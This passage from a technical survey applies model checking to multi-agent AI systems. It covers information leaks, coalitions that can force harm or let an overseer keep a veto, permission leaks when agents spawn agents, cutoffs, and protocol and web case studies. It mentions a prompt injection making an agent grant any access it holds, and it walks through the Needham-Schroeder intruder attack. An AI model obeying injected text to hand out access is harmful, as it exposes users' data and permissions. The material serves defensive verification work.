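This doesn't always work for hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that compares only possible outputs. But a program that always outputs the secret bit is a valid implementation of that system, and it leaks the secret. A permissive model of the calendar agent has the same problem. The model may propose either time for either kind of appointment, so its possible proposals don't depend on the secret, even though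 the real agent's do.

The self-composition formula above is stricter, and the permissive model fails it. But checking it would also produce a spurious counterexample for an agent that never looks at the reason for the appointment, since the two copies could make different choices.

The modeller can avoid this by treating the agent's choice as an unknown function of what the agent can see, and giving both copies the same function. With two kinds of appointment and two times, there are four functions from kind to time. The checker tries all four and finds the two that leak. If ordinary code removes the reason before the agent sees the calendar, only two functions remain, "always 3 PM" and "always 4 PM", and neither leaks. A language model usually samples its output at random, and the modeller can represent this randomness as another input that both copies share.

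#### Cost and timing

Comparing two runs takes more computation than checking one. A system with n reachable states can have up to n² reachable pairs, so the processor model, with about 12 million states, could have over 100 trillion. Existing tools can still compare runs of small models. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* explains how to use self-composition with TLA tools and describes extending it to a larger class of hyperproperties.

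Clarkson and colleagues instead used HyperLTL, a temporal logic whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. It can express policies that require a matching run to exist, which self-composition alone did not seem able to handle. Their prototype checked models of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less but did not scale to models of up to 1,000. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) lists two later HyperLTL checkers, MCHyper and HyperQube.

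Both HyperLTL and the formula above compare runs in lockstep. If the agent makes one extra tool call in one run and then sends the same email, the two runs will differ for a step, and the checker will report a leak. If every run ends, the modeller can avoid this by comparing the emails only when both runs have finished. The same paper introduces a logic for runs that proceed at different speeds. Model checking for it is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can handle every case, but the paper identifies restricted versions that still cover noninterference.

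Waiting until both copies finish can hide a real leak, though. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. It outputs nothing secret but takes longer when the number is larger. If the calendar agent looks up travel times only for medical appointments, Bob might learn something from how long its email takes to arrive.

### What a group of agents can force

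A reachable unsafe state means that harm is possible if every agent happens to make the wrong choice. It doesn't show which agents could cause the harm on their own. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic for this, called ATL, which treats the system as a game. Older temporal logics have operators for "on all runs" and "on some run". ATL replaces these with what van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, call cooperation modalities, which refer to what a group of agents can achieve together. The formula

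⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F Unsafe

is true if agents A and B have a strategy that eventually leads to an unsafe state whatever the other agents do.

Suppose a large payment needs approval from two of three agents, A, B and C, and the unsafe outcome is paying the wrong person. An ordinary search finds that outcome because A and B might both approve the wrong payment, but it would also find it if one approval were enough. ATL distinguishes the two designs. If one approval is enough, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F Unsafe is true. If two are necessary, that formula is false because B and C can refuse, but ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F Unsafe is true, so an attacker would have to control two agents to be sure of succeeding.

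ATL can also express whether an overseer can guarantee safety. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G ¬Unsafe is true if C can keep the system out of unsafe states forever, whatever A and B do. It is false when any two agents can approve a payment, because A and B can outvote C, but it becomes true if C is given a veto.

Alur and colleagues showed that the time needed to check an ATL formula grows only linearly with the size of the game and the length of the formula. MCMAS, a model checker that researchers at Imperial College London built for multi-agent systems, accepts both ATL formulas and formulas about what each agent knows. In basic ATL, a strategy may depend on the entire global state, but a real agent sees only part of it. An attacker who controls A and B, or an overseer, may therefore be weaker than the formula implies.

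If the agents outside the group follow fixed, deterministic rules, the modeller need only let the group choose any action and run an ordinary search for an unsafe state. None of these formulas expresses how likely a harm is, because that would require probabilities for the agents' choices.

### Losses that nobody listed

One objection is that somebody still has to foresee the unsafe outcome and write a predicate for it. A search can find unforeseen routes to an outcome only if that outcome has been specified.

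Stating losses partly answers this. There are far fewer kinds of loss than routes to them, and a new tool often adds routes without adding a new kind of loss. People can also often say what they would hate to lose without knowing how the system works. The calendar user doesn't have to understand tools or prompts to want a medical appointment kept private.

A list of losses can still be incomplete. Doshi and colleagues mention that the calendar agent might delete critical events, yet neither of their two example requirements covers this. An agent that deleted an important meeting and promptly told every attendee would satisfy both.

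Analysts can also draw the system boundary in the wrong place. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that an STPA assisted by a language model always covers the target system, such as an aircraft or an infusion pump, and never the analysis tool itself. Applying STPA to such a tool revealed hazards that the usual analysis never raises, such as the tool emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved, or somebody tampering with the system description to steer the analysis.

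Even when the list is right, the formula may not mean what its author intended. Dantas and colleagues rank the accurate translation of requirements into formulas among the most important open problems. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language were semantically correct. Someone therefore still needs to check a formula written by a language model, for example by trying it on a few states that are clearly harmful and a few that clearly aren't.

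A modeller can cover some unlisted losses by describing what the task may change and treating every other change as unsafe. For the calendar agent, the permitted changes might be the time of the clashing meeting and new messages in its attendees' inboxes. Deleting another event would then count as unsafe even if nobody had thought of it. This produces more false alarms, because agents often do harmless things that nobody listed. Somebody also has to write the list of permitted changes for each kind of task. The check would still miss a meeting moved to 3 AM and any damage to something the model has no variable for.

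## Theorems on what a finite search can establish

Searches of large systems often reach their bound without finding a counterexample, and this result is harder to interpret than a counterexample or a completed search. Theorists have found conditions under which it proves that no counterexample exists, and have shown that for some kinds of system no method can always determine whether one exists.

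### How fast the states multiply

If each of n agents has k local states, there are up to kⁿ global states, and a shared part with m possible values raises this maximum to m × kⁿ. For example, an agent might be at any of four stages of its task, hold any of eight sets of permissions, and have up to three messages waiting, each one of five kinds. Its inbox then has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 possible contents, so the agent has 4 × 8 × 156 = 4,992 local states.

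| Agents | Combinations | Time at a million states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,992 | 0.005 seconds |
| 2 | about 25 million | 25 seconds |
| 3 | about 124 billion | a day and a half |
| 4 | about 620 trillion | 20 years |

These are upper limits, since the agents' rules usually make many combinations unreachable. But a permissive model rules out fewer combinations, and it is often the only defensible way to describe a language model.

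Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives a procedure whose running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph of global states, but that graph can be very large.

A cleverer method might avoid listing the states, but probably not in every case. Deciding whether several finite machines running together can reach a given global state is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input and is as hard as any other problem solvable within such a limit. Little memory is needed because a program could in principle guess a path one step at a time and remember only the current global state. But every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and most theorists expect that to remain so.

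*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for checking groups of agents that learned their behavior by trial and error. A model of everything the agents could do would generally have too many states to build, so the tool builds only the part that the trained agents would reach. At each state, it queries every agent for its action and follows only those actions. If an agent chooses at random, the tool uses its most probable action. This makes larger systems manageable, but with language models it would leave out the unlikely tool calls that a safety check is supposed to cover.

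### Searching fewer states

Symmetry reduction treats two global states as one if they differ only in which agent is in which local state. Ten agents with five local states each have 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Counting only how many agents are in each local state reduces these to 1,001 cases. This is valid only if the agents follow identical rules and the unsafe predicate does not depend on any agent's identity. It can therefore work for ten copies of one worker agent, but not for a reader, a summariser and a publisher, which follow different rules.

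Partial-order reduction lets a checker avoid exploring every order of steps. If ten agents each take one private step, there are 3,628,800 possible orders and 1,024 states along the way. All the orders end in the same state, so the checker can follow one of them and visit 11 states. This is valid only if the steps do not affect one another and the unsafe predicate does not distinguish the skipped states from the visited ones. In the shared account, one agent's payment changes what the other reads, and the overdraft depends on the order of those two steps, so the checker has to explore both orders. The method saves little work when agents constantly read and write the same files.

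### When a bounded depth is enough

A search to depth k covers every run of up to k steps. It covers every reachable state only if k is at least the reachability diameter, which was 5 for the three-agent leak. The diameter can be far larger than one would guess from a small model. Suppose ten agents each hold one bit of a binary counter that goes up by one at each step. The state in which all ten bits are 1 is 1,023 steps from the start. A search that stops at Apalache's default of ten steps would reach 11 of the 1,024 states.

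A solver can bound the diameter by looking for a run of k + 1 steps that never visits the same state twice. If there is none, every reachable state is within k steps of the start, because a shortest path never repeats a state. This avoids calculating the diameter by visiting every state, which would be pointless because the checker could test the predicate on each state during the same search. In the three-agent model, the longest run without a repeat is Read, Write, Summarise, Post, Write, so checking runs of up to five steps is enough.

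This test can require a much deeper search than necessary. If a variable can jump from any of 1,000 values to any other, every value is reachable in one step, but a run can take 999 steps without repeating a value.

Limits on tool calls can make it easier to show that a finite search is complete. If a platform stops each of three agents after 20 tool calls, they can make at most 60 calls in total. If every step in the model is one of those calls, a search to 60 steps is complete. Ordinary code has to enforce the limit. Incoming emails and user actions are also steps, so they need their own limits.

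### Whether a permission can leak

So far the number of agents has been fixed, but many platforms let an agent start other agents and pass permissions to them. Without a limit on this, the number of global states is infinite.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied the same situation for processes and files. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a process, and a column for each object, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights the subject has to the object. A finite set of commands changes the table. A command can test whether certain rights are present, and then add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. Commands have no loops and cannot test whether a right is absent.

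In this notation, an agent that starts a worker and lets it read a file might use the command

```
command SPAWN(boss, worker, file)
  if read in (boss, file) then
    create subject worker
    enter own into (boss, worker)
    enter read into (worker, file)
end
```

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can add a particular right to a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak. They proved that the question is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table.

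#### Why no algorithm exists

The proof makes the table behave like a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with an endless tape of cells. Its head reads and writes one cell at a time according to a finite list of rules. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches its final state.

Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject whose cell contains the symbol X has a right called X to itself, and the subject under the head also has a right named after the machine's current state.

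Each kind of move has its own command. Suppose the machine is in state q and reads X, and its rule is to write Y, change to state p and move left. The command checks that the subject for the current cell has the rights q and X to itself and that its left neighbour owns it. The command then replaces both rights with Y and gives the left neighbour the right p to itself. When the head moves right past the last cell used so far, a command creates a subject for the new cell.

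The right named after the final state leaks exactly when the Turing machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decides whether a right leaks could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

The construction needs unlimited creation because the tape must be able to grow. The subjects can be simple, since each command only tests for a few rights and changes a few cells. The construction also works for a single fixed set of commands if they imitate a universal machine, one that can run any other machine's program, so a platform does not necessarily avoid the problem by fixing its permission rules.

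Despite the theorem, a search that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will find any leak that exists, because a leak takes finitely many steps, but it may never stop on a safe system. Someone may also be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues expected people who verify operating systems to work on restricted or individual cases, and thought they had probably realised this already.

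#### Restrictions that make the question decidable

| Restriction | What is known |
|---|---|
| No command creates anything | Decidable, but PSPACE-complete |
| Each command makes only one change to the table | Decidable, and NP-complete if the commands are part of the question |
| Rights move only by fixed "take" and "grant" rules | Decidable in linear time |
| Creation never goes in circles, and an agent that creates another of its own type gives it no extra rights | Decidable |

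If the system cannot create objects, the table can take only finitely many forms. Harrison and colleagues point out that every real system limits how many objects it can hold, so the question is decidable in practice, but the limit does not make it easy to answer.

If each command makes only one change, no command can both create a worker and give it rights. For this case, the 1976 paper gives a maximum length for the shortest sequence of commands leading to a leak, so a search up to that length is complete. With g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects (including the subjects), the maximum is g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1. For four kinds of right, three agents and five files, that is 145 commands.

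Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof, which several textbooks had reproduced. The proof assumes that deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. Under the 1976 definition, a leak occurs when a right is entered in a cell that lacked it just before the change. If the only agent can already read the only file, entering the read right again is therefore not a leak, but deleting it and then entering it is. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof and showed that the problem is still in NP, so every leak has evidence that a computer can check quickly. But the figure of 145 depends on the faulty assumption. They also argue for a more natural definition, in which a leak puts a right where it was absent at the start. The general question is also undecidable under that definition.

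The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* traces the take and grant rules to a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. Minsky and later Sandhu studied the boundary between that easy case and the general one. The last row of the table is Sandhu's 1988 "acyclic attenuating" restriction.

Agent platforms can use these restrictions as design rules. For example, a planner might start researchers, and researchers might start readers, but readers could never start planners. An agent that starts a copy of itself would pass on no more than its own permissions. Under such rules, an algorithm can determine which permissions an agent's descendants might acquire, no matter how many descendants there are. SPAWN already passes on only a right that the boss has, but every command on a platform must follow the rules.

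Harrison and colleagues recommend removing reliable subjects from the table before asking whether the system is safe. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because the owner of a file can grant access to it. An AI agent that reads outside text should usually stay in the table even if its developer trusts it, because a prompt injection could make it grant any access it can.

### Systems of any size

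Even if agents cannot start other agents, the modeller may not know how many there will be. A company might run three copies of a purchasing agent or three hundred. Checking the system with any one number of agents is a finite search, but there is no largest number. Theorists call the problem of checking it for every number parameterised verification.

According to Kouvaros in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that verifying a system for every number of agents is undecidable in general. One way to see why is that n agents in a line can imitate a Turing machine with n tape cells, each agent acting as one cell. The unrestricted Turing machine reaches its final state exactly when a line of some length does. This works even though each agent is a small finite machine and no agents are added during a run.

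#### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size determines whether larger systems can reach an unsafe state. For the shared account, which starts with 100 euros, the cutoff for the predicate balance < 0 is two. One purchasing agent cannot overdraw the account, but two can, and so can any larger group, since the extra agents may stay idle.

Now suppose the bank tolerates overdrafts of up to 500, so the unsafe predicate is balance < −500. In the worst case, all n agents read 100 before any pays 60, which leaves 100 − 60n. Ten agents bring the balance to exactly −500, which is still allowed, and eleven bring it to −560. The cutoff is now eleven, although the agents' rules have not changed, and a check of every size up to ten would find no unsafe state.

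Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied when a cutoff exists and how to compute one. Their agents are copies of a finite template and share an environment, which for AI agents would include tools and files. The results depend on how the agents interact:

- If all agents move in lockstep, a cutoff always exists and a procedure finds it.
- If they move independently and communicate by broadcast, there is also a sound and complete technique for finding cutoffs.
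- If they can also interact one at a time with the environment, there are efficient procedures under further conditions.

For one-to-one interactions, the environment must never block an interaction when there is only one agent. If, in addition, each interaction is possible in only one configuration of the environment, computing the cutoff takes time linear in the size of the template. Without this second condition, it takes exponential time. A payment tool that refuses a lone agent's second request seems to break the first condition, so these results may not cover ordinary rate limits.

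Some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros reports that these are often systems in which the number of times a behavior can repeat depends on the exact number of agents, and he regards them as impractical. However, a group of AI agents that may each retry a failed request once is fairly similar, because the total number of retries depends on the size of the group.

Later work by Kouvaros and colleagues covers systems with several roles, and agents that join or leave during a run. Their tool, MCMAS-P, verified gathering and foraging algorithms for swarms of any number of robots. Gavin Lowe had earlier shown by hand that a result about an authentication protocol in a small system extends to systems of every size.

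#### Searching backwards from the harm

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2021), in *SMT-based Safety Checking of Parameterized Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid cutoffs by describing the unsafe states with a formula that begins "there is an agent such that". The formula covers three agents or three thousand. The search starts from this formula and works backwards:

1. Ask a solver whether any initial state satisfies the formula. If one does, the system is unsafe.
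2. Compute a formula for all states from which one step leads into the current set.
3. Stop and report "safe" if this adds no new states. Otherwise, repeat from step 1 with the new formula.

In the example, robots try to enter a protected room, C, through rooms A and B. A security system blocks the way from B to C unless a robot in A has switched it off, and it turns on again whenever a robot moves from A to B. Entering C sets off a pulse that disables at least one robot there. The question is whether a working robot can be in C after the pulse.

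The failure can occur, but only with at least three robots. Two go to B, a third stays in A and switches off the security system, and the two then enter C together, where the pulse may disable only one of them. A check with one or two robots would find nothing wrong, but the backward search found the failure without anyone choosing the number of robots. The search took 56 seconds with one solver and 2 minutes 22 seconds with another.

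Felli and colleagues prove that the search always stops if the system is unsafe, and that its answer is correct whenever it stops. On a safe system the search may run forever, but they prove that it stops if every formula in it is "local", meaning that the formula compares each agent's variables with constants but never with another agent's variables. For example, "one agent is in room A and another is in room B" is local, but "two agents are in the same room, whichever room that is" is not. A rule that lets an agent act only if its copy of a file matches another agent's copy would break this condition, so the search would no longer be guaranteed to stop on a safe system.

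The method can't yet handle the account with a limit of −500, because arithmetic is future work. Databases that agents can write to are also future work, although the environment could include a shared note with a few possible values.

### The small scope hypothesis

No cutoff is known for most models, so engineers often rely on the small scope hypothesis. It holds that most faults have a small counterexample, so checking every case up to a small size finds most faults. Alloy's scopes are based on this idea.

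Such a theorem cannot hold for all systems. If a method could compute, for any permission system, a number of agents and files large enough to expose every possible leak, a finite search up to that number would settle whether the system can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can settle this for every permission system. The account is a more everyday exception, since for any number of agents there is an overdraft limit that takes one more agent to break.

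The small scope hypothesis is a claim about the faults that people typically make, and the evidence for it is empirical. In many Alloy case studies, analysts searched several scopes and noticed afterwards that a small one would have revealed every bug they found. This is weak evidence, because the searches could not have found a bug that needed more objects than the largest scope allowed.

Other researchers planted faults in programs, usually small changes to the code that imitate a programmer's slips, and tested the programs on all small inputs. For answer set programs, a kind of logic program, the tests caught a high proportion of the faults, though a later study found that the results varied between benchmarks. Catching planted faults is only weak evidence that such tests would catch harms that emerge when many agents interact and each follows its own rules correctly.

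Failures in running systems are better evidence. Researchers sampled 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and HBase. Almost all the failures could be reproduced on three or fewer machines, though such systems typically run on a very large number. Reproducing them typically took several inputs in a particular order. This suggests modelling a few agents for many steps rather than many agents for a few steps. The machines in these systems ran ordinary code, so the result may not carry over to AI agents. Hardware has exceptions to this pattern too, such as the bug in the EV6 processor's protocol.

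#### Cascades and majorities

Most leaks and unauthorized payments probably fit the hypothesis, because they require only a few agents. Even if a hundred agents share the note in the three-agent example, a reader, a summariser and a publisher are enough to get the secret onto the page.

A model with few agents can miss failures that depend on how many agents take part. With two or three agents, it can show a cascade in which one agent's error causes the next agent's, but not the retries of 1,000 agents overloading a server that handles 900 requests at a time. The modeller can scale the numbers down, for instance by using three agents and a server that handles two requests at a time. Similarly, if the account's overdraft limit is changed from −500 to −50, three agents are enough to exceed it. But the model checker cannot establish that the small version fails for the same reasons as the large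 one, so someone has to argue that separately.

Checking a smaller model is riskier when agents vote. Three or five agents that all vote yes or no can never tie, but four can, so checks with three and five agents would both miss a fault in how the system handles ties. An Alloy check with a scope of five would also cover four agents, because a scope includes all smaller sizes, but in TLC the modeller often fixes one number per check. Some designs need too many agents for a very small model. For example, without signed messages, a group needs at least four members to guarantee agreement when one may behave arbitrarily.

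The backward search of Felli and colleagues can express "at least three agents have approved" by naming three different agents, but not "more than half have approved", because constraints on the number of agents are also left to future work. Kouvaros describes a procedure for proportions, which checks whether a system of any size tolerates a given ratio of faulty to non-faulty agents. A later method finds the highest ratio the system can tolerate.

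## Case studies from security protocols, the web and cloud systems

Engineers ran finite searches on security protocols, browsers and databases long before anyone tried them on AI agents. Several of these searches found faults that the designers and reviewers had missed. The cases differ in how much of the fault the modeller had to describe before running the search.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

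In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users of a network confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with A's public key, but only A can decrypt it. The users also exchange nonces, random numbers that each of them makes up for a single run of the protocol. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), checked a version with three messages:

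| Message | Direction | Contents | Who can decrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | A's nonce and A's name | B |
| 2 | B to A | A's nonce and B's nonce | A |
| 3 | A to B | B's nonce | B |

The protocol looks sound. Only B can read message 1, so whoever sends A's nonce back should be B. Only A can read message 2, so whoever sends B's nonce back should be A.

Lowe's model had one user who starts a session, one who responds, and an intruder. Each honest user had a single nonce and so could take part in one run. The unsafe outcome was that B accepts a session with A although A never tried to start one with B. FDR, the model checker, tests whether every run of a model is also a run that a specification allows. It returned a counterexample with six messages. Call the intruder X:

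| Step | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends X its nonce and name, encrypted for X | X learns A's nonce |
| 2 | X sends B the same contents, encrypted for B | B thinks A is starting a session |
| 3 | B replies to A with both nonces, encrypted for A | X intercepts the reply but can't read it |
| 4 | X sends that reply to A unchanged | A takes it for X's own reply |
| 5 | A sends X B's nonce, encrypted for X | X learns B's nonce |
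| 6 | X sends B that nonce, encrypted for B | B accepts a session with A |

X doesn't need to break the encryption, because A decrypts B's nonce for it in step 5. If B were a bank, it might accept instructions from X as if they came from A.

Lowe reported the attack in a letter in 1995, 17 years after the protocol was published, so he already knew about it when he wrote the 1996 paper. In between, Needham and two colleagues had published an incorrect proof that the protocol worked.

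The attack is possible in the model because A may start a session with X, an ordinary user with its own key whom A has no reason to avoid. If the modeller had let A contact only B, X would never have received a nonce that it could read, and this attack would not have been possible. The modeller had to allow for a dishonest participant but did not have to think of step 4 in advance.

The same model could not have revealed an older attack on the protocol. The full version has seven messages, four of which are used to fetch the users' public keys from a server. An intruder can replay old, compromised keys in those four messages. Lowe left those messages out, which amounts to assuming that both users already have the right keys.

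### Powers instead of attacks

Lowe's intruder is an example of the Dolev-Yao adversary, which takes its name from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in the early 1980s. The modeller specifies what the adversary can do with messages and does not list any attacks. Lowe's intruder can

- overhear or intercept any message
- decrypt messages encrypted with its own public key
- build and send new messages from what it knows
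- replay an encrypted message that it can't read

The intruder's local state is the set of things it knows, which grows with each message it sees. At every point, the intruder may send anything it can derive from this set, and the checker explores all these nondeterministic choices. Step 4 of the attack is one of these choices. Researchers have since adapted this adversary to AI agents.

These powers can produce infinitely many messages, since the intruder could keep joining nonces into longer strings. Lowe kept the search finite by letting the intruder send only messages in the protocol's three forms. The number of runs also needs a limit. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, a 2017 tutorial, shows that analysing protocols is undecidable if the number of runs is unlimited. Tools such as ProVerif accept unlimited runs anyway, but they may never stop.

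A list of an intruder's powers is much shorter than a list of attacks, but it can also be incomplete. The intruder in Lowe's model can only replay an encrypted message whole. But with cipher block chaining, a common encryption method, an intruder can sometimes split one encrypted message into several valid ones. Lowe warns that his results don't hold in that case.

### From one run to any number of runs

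Lowe repaired the protocol by adding B's name to the encrypted part of message 2. In step 4 of the attack, A would then find B's name where it expected X's, and would stop. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in the small system.

A larger system might still have had one, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a system of any size would also appear in the small one. For an attack in which X impersonates A to B, the argument goes as follows:

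1. X must return B's nonce to B.
2. B sent this nonce encrypted for A, so X can't read it there. X can only pass the message on to A in another run and learn something from A's answer.
3. The message now contains B's name, so A accepts it only in a run that A started with B.
4. A therefore did try to start a session with B, and B was right to accept.

If X instead impersonates B to A, similar reasoning shows that X needs only one additional run, with the real B. The small system that FDR had already searched allows that run. Several intruders are no stronger than one, because giving them all the same name and key turns their attack into one by a single intruder.

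The proof assumes that honest users always choose fresh nonces, that X learns no new decryption keys during a run, and that nobody can mistake the encrypted part of one message type for that of another. It also assumes that the values of other users' nonces don't affect how honest users act. This last assumption is reasonable for a program that only copies and compares nonces. A language model may react to anything in a message, so a similar proof for AI agents would need ordinary code to handle nonces or similar values.

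### Attack graphs

Security researchers have also put known attacks directly into the model. In 2000 Ritchey and Ammann proposed model checking computer networks whose weaknesses are already known. The modeller enters the machines, the connections between them, and an action for each known exploit. Each action's condition is what the attacker needs to use the exploit, and its effect is what the attacker gains. The unsafe predicate might be that the attacker controls the database server. The search is finite because the lists of machines and exploits are finite.

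Suppose a company's database accepts connections only from its web server. One exploit gives an outsider control of the web server, and another gives control of the database to anyone who can connect to it. The model checker returns a counterexample in which the attacker uses the first exploit and then the second, which an administrator might have considered harmless because outsiders cannot connect to the database directly.

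In 2002 Sheyner and colleagues modified a model checker to return all counterexamples as a single graph, which lets an administrator look for a set of repairs that blocks every attack route.

This is useful when there are hundreds of machines and exploits, since nobody can work out all the combinations by hand. But the search can only use exploits that someone has entered. If Lowe had modelled his intruder this way, he would have had to enter the trick in step 4 himself.

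### The web platform

Browsers have a similar problem to systems of AI agents, because each new feature can interact with all the older ones. The usual safeguard is for experts to review each specification by hand, which *WebSpec* (Veronese, Farinier and colleagues, 2022) describes as error-prone because of these interactions.

*Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010) presents an Alloy model of about 2,000 lines that covers browsers, servers, scripts and the requests between them. The weakest attacker runs a website that the user visits. It can respond to requests to its own site however it likes and use the same browser functions as any other site, but it can't read or forge other people's traffic. Stronger attackers can also control the network or place content on honest sites.

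An outcome is unsafe if a new feature breaks a rule that existing sites rely on, such as that a browser never lets one site send a delete request to another, or if an honest server acts on a request that the attacker helped to cause. To express the second condition, the model records the cause of every request. *Alloy*, an article that works through a toy version of the model, points out that these causes are not part of the real mechanism and exist only so that the property can be stated.

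The team added five security mechanisms to the model, one at a time, with a scope of eight for each main type of object. Alloy found a fault in every one:

| Mechanism | Lines added | Fault | Already known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin header | 25 | The attacker redirects an honest site's request back to it, and the site trusts the request | yes |
| Cross-Origin Resource Sharing | 80 | A redirect lets the attacker answer a permission check meant for another server | yes |
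| Referer validation | 35 | The attacker redirects a request back to the honest site that it came from | no |
| HTML5 forms | 20 | A redirect sends an honest server a type of request it should never get from another site | no |
| WebAuth | 214 | A link logs the user in under the attacker's account | no |

The Origin header is a label that the browser puts on a request to show which site sent it. If an honest site sends a request to an attacker's server, the attacker can reply with a redirect that makes the browser send the request on to the honest site. The request still carries the honest site's own label, so the site accepts it. Some of the same researchers had proposed the header, and neither they nor their reviewers had noticed the problem. Hundreds of experts had reviewed HTML5 without finding the fault in its forms.

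Four of the five faults depend on redirects. The designers of Referer validation had also checked their mechanism with Alloy and concluded that it was secure, but their model had no redirects. Alloy found the attack when the model included them.

Akhawe and colleagues also benefited from leaving the servers' behavior open. Many real sites have a page that redirects visitors to any address they supply, and the attack on Cross-Origin Resource Sharing can use such a page. The model had no specific rule about these pages, but it allowed servers to redirect anywhere, so the checker included such redirects in its search.

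The two known faults are weaker evidence than the three new ones, because the team knew what it was looking for. Both also involve redirects, which gave the team good reason to include redirects in the model. The new faults were real. The team confirmed the WebAuth attack on Stanford's login system, and the HTML5 working group adopted the proposed fix.

The model left out errors in the browsers' own code. It also assumed that users never mistake the attacker's site for an honest one, so no search could have found a phishing attack. The evidence for the repairs is weaker than the evidence for the faults. The solver ran out of memory at any scope above eight when it checked the repaired version of HTML5 forms.

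### Chord

Chord is a method for spreading data over many computers without a central server. The computers form a ring in order of their identifying numbers. Each computer stores a pointer to the next one, its successor, and a spare pointer to the one after that. Two of the papers that introduced Chord list "provable correctness" among its distinguishing features.

*Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) models the Chord protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy. The model has seven kinds of event, in which members join, fail or repair their pointers. It has no attacker, and it makes the same assumptions about failures as the original Chord papers. The worst outcomes are states the protocol can never repair, such as a ring split in two. None of the properties that Chord's designers had listed as invariants held in every reachable state of the original version.

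The smallest split starts with a ring of two members, 25 and 60:

1. Members 19 and 31 join, and the ring becomes 19, 25, 31, 60. Member 25 now points to 31, and 60 points to 19.
2. The spare pointers of 25 and 60 are out of date. In a ring of two, the member after the next one is the member itself, so each still has a spare pointer to itself.
3. Members 19 and 31 fail.
4. Members 25 and 60 switch to their spare pointers. Each is now a ring of one, and neither has any way to find the other.

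The full sequence involves only four computers but has 14 events, because a new member needs several rounds of pointer updates. The Alloy Analyzer could handle networks of five to eight members, but only for runs of fewer than five events.

Zave therefore had to help the analyzer find these counterexamples. She proposed an invariant and had the analyzer look for a single event that would break it. She then decided whether the state before the event could occur, or whether the state after it was harmful, and adjusted the invariant. When this process didn't converge, she worked backwards by hand from a bad state to the start. The resulting runs typically had about 20 events, and the analyzer could confirm them because it no longer had to search.

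Wee (2003), in *Chord*, had earlier used an Alloy model of the protocol to check whether a search for data reaches the right member in networks of up to four members, and found nothing wrong. The model represented one fixed state at a time, with no joins or failures, so it could not have shown the ring splitting.

Wee also tested a deliberately faulty lookup rule that puts no restriction on the answer when the ring has only one member. If that member is the only computer in the model, the answer is always right because there is no other computer to return. The check failed as expected only because the model also contained computers outside the ring. Leaving them out would be the same kind of mistake as giving a note variable no "unlabelled" value.

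It is unclear how much the faults in Chord mattered in practice. In a review printed with Zave's paper, David Wetherall notes that deployed systems may have other ways of dealing with a broken ring. Zave used the published papers to assemble a better version, which "may be correct", and a later version of the protocol has a correctness proof.

### DynamoDB

Zave's results led an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to try Alloy. He found it couldn't conveniently represent the data structures he needed, and moved to TLA+. Newcombe and colleagues describe this in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015).

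The first big success was with DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed its replication had already tested it extensively with lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had written informal proofs that exposed several errors. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks.

AWS engineers begin such a specification by stating what must always be true, for example that all committed data is present and correct. They then describe the design and everything that can happen around it, including network and disk errors, crashes, restarts, the loss of a data centre and the actions of human operators.

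TLC ran on ten machines and found that DynamoDB could lose data if certain failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps. Even with only two choices at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so testing was unlikely to reach this one. The engineers worry about such sequences because they have seen combinations of events at least as complicated in their running systems.

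The engineer had done a lot of testing and review, and he is convinced that more would not have found the fault, though no experiment has tested this. The model already included machine crashes and lost messages, and the search found an order of these events that destroys data.

#### Slowdowns and outdated models

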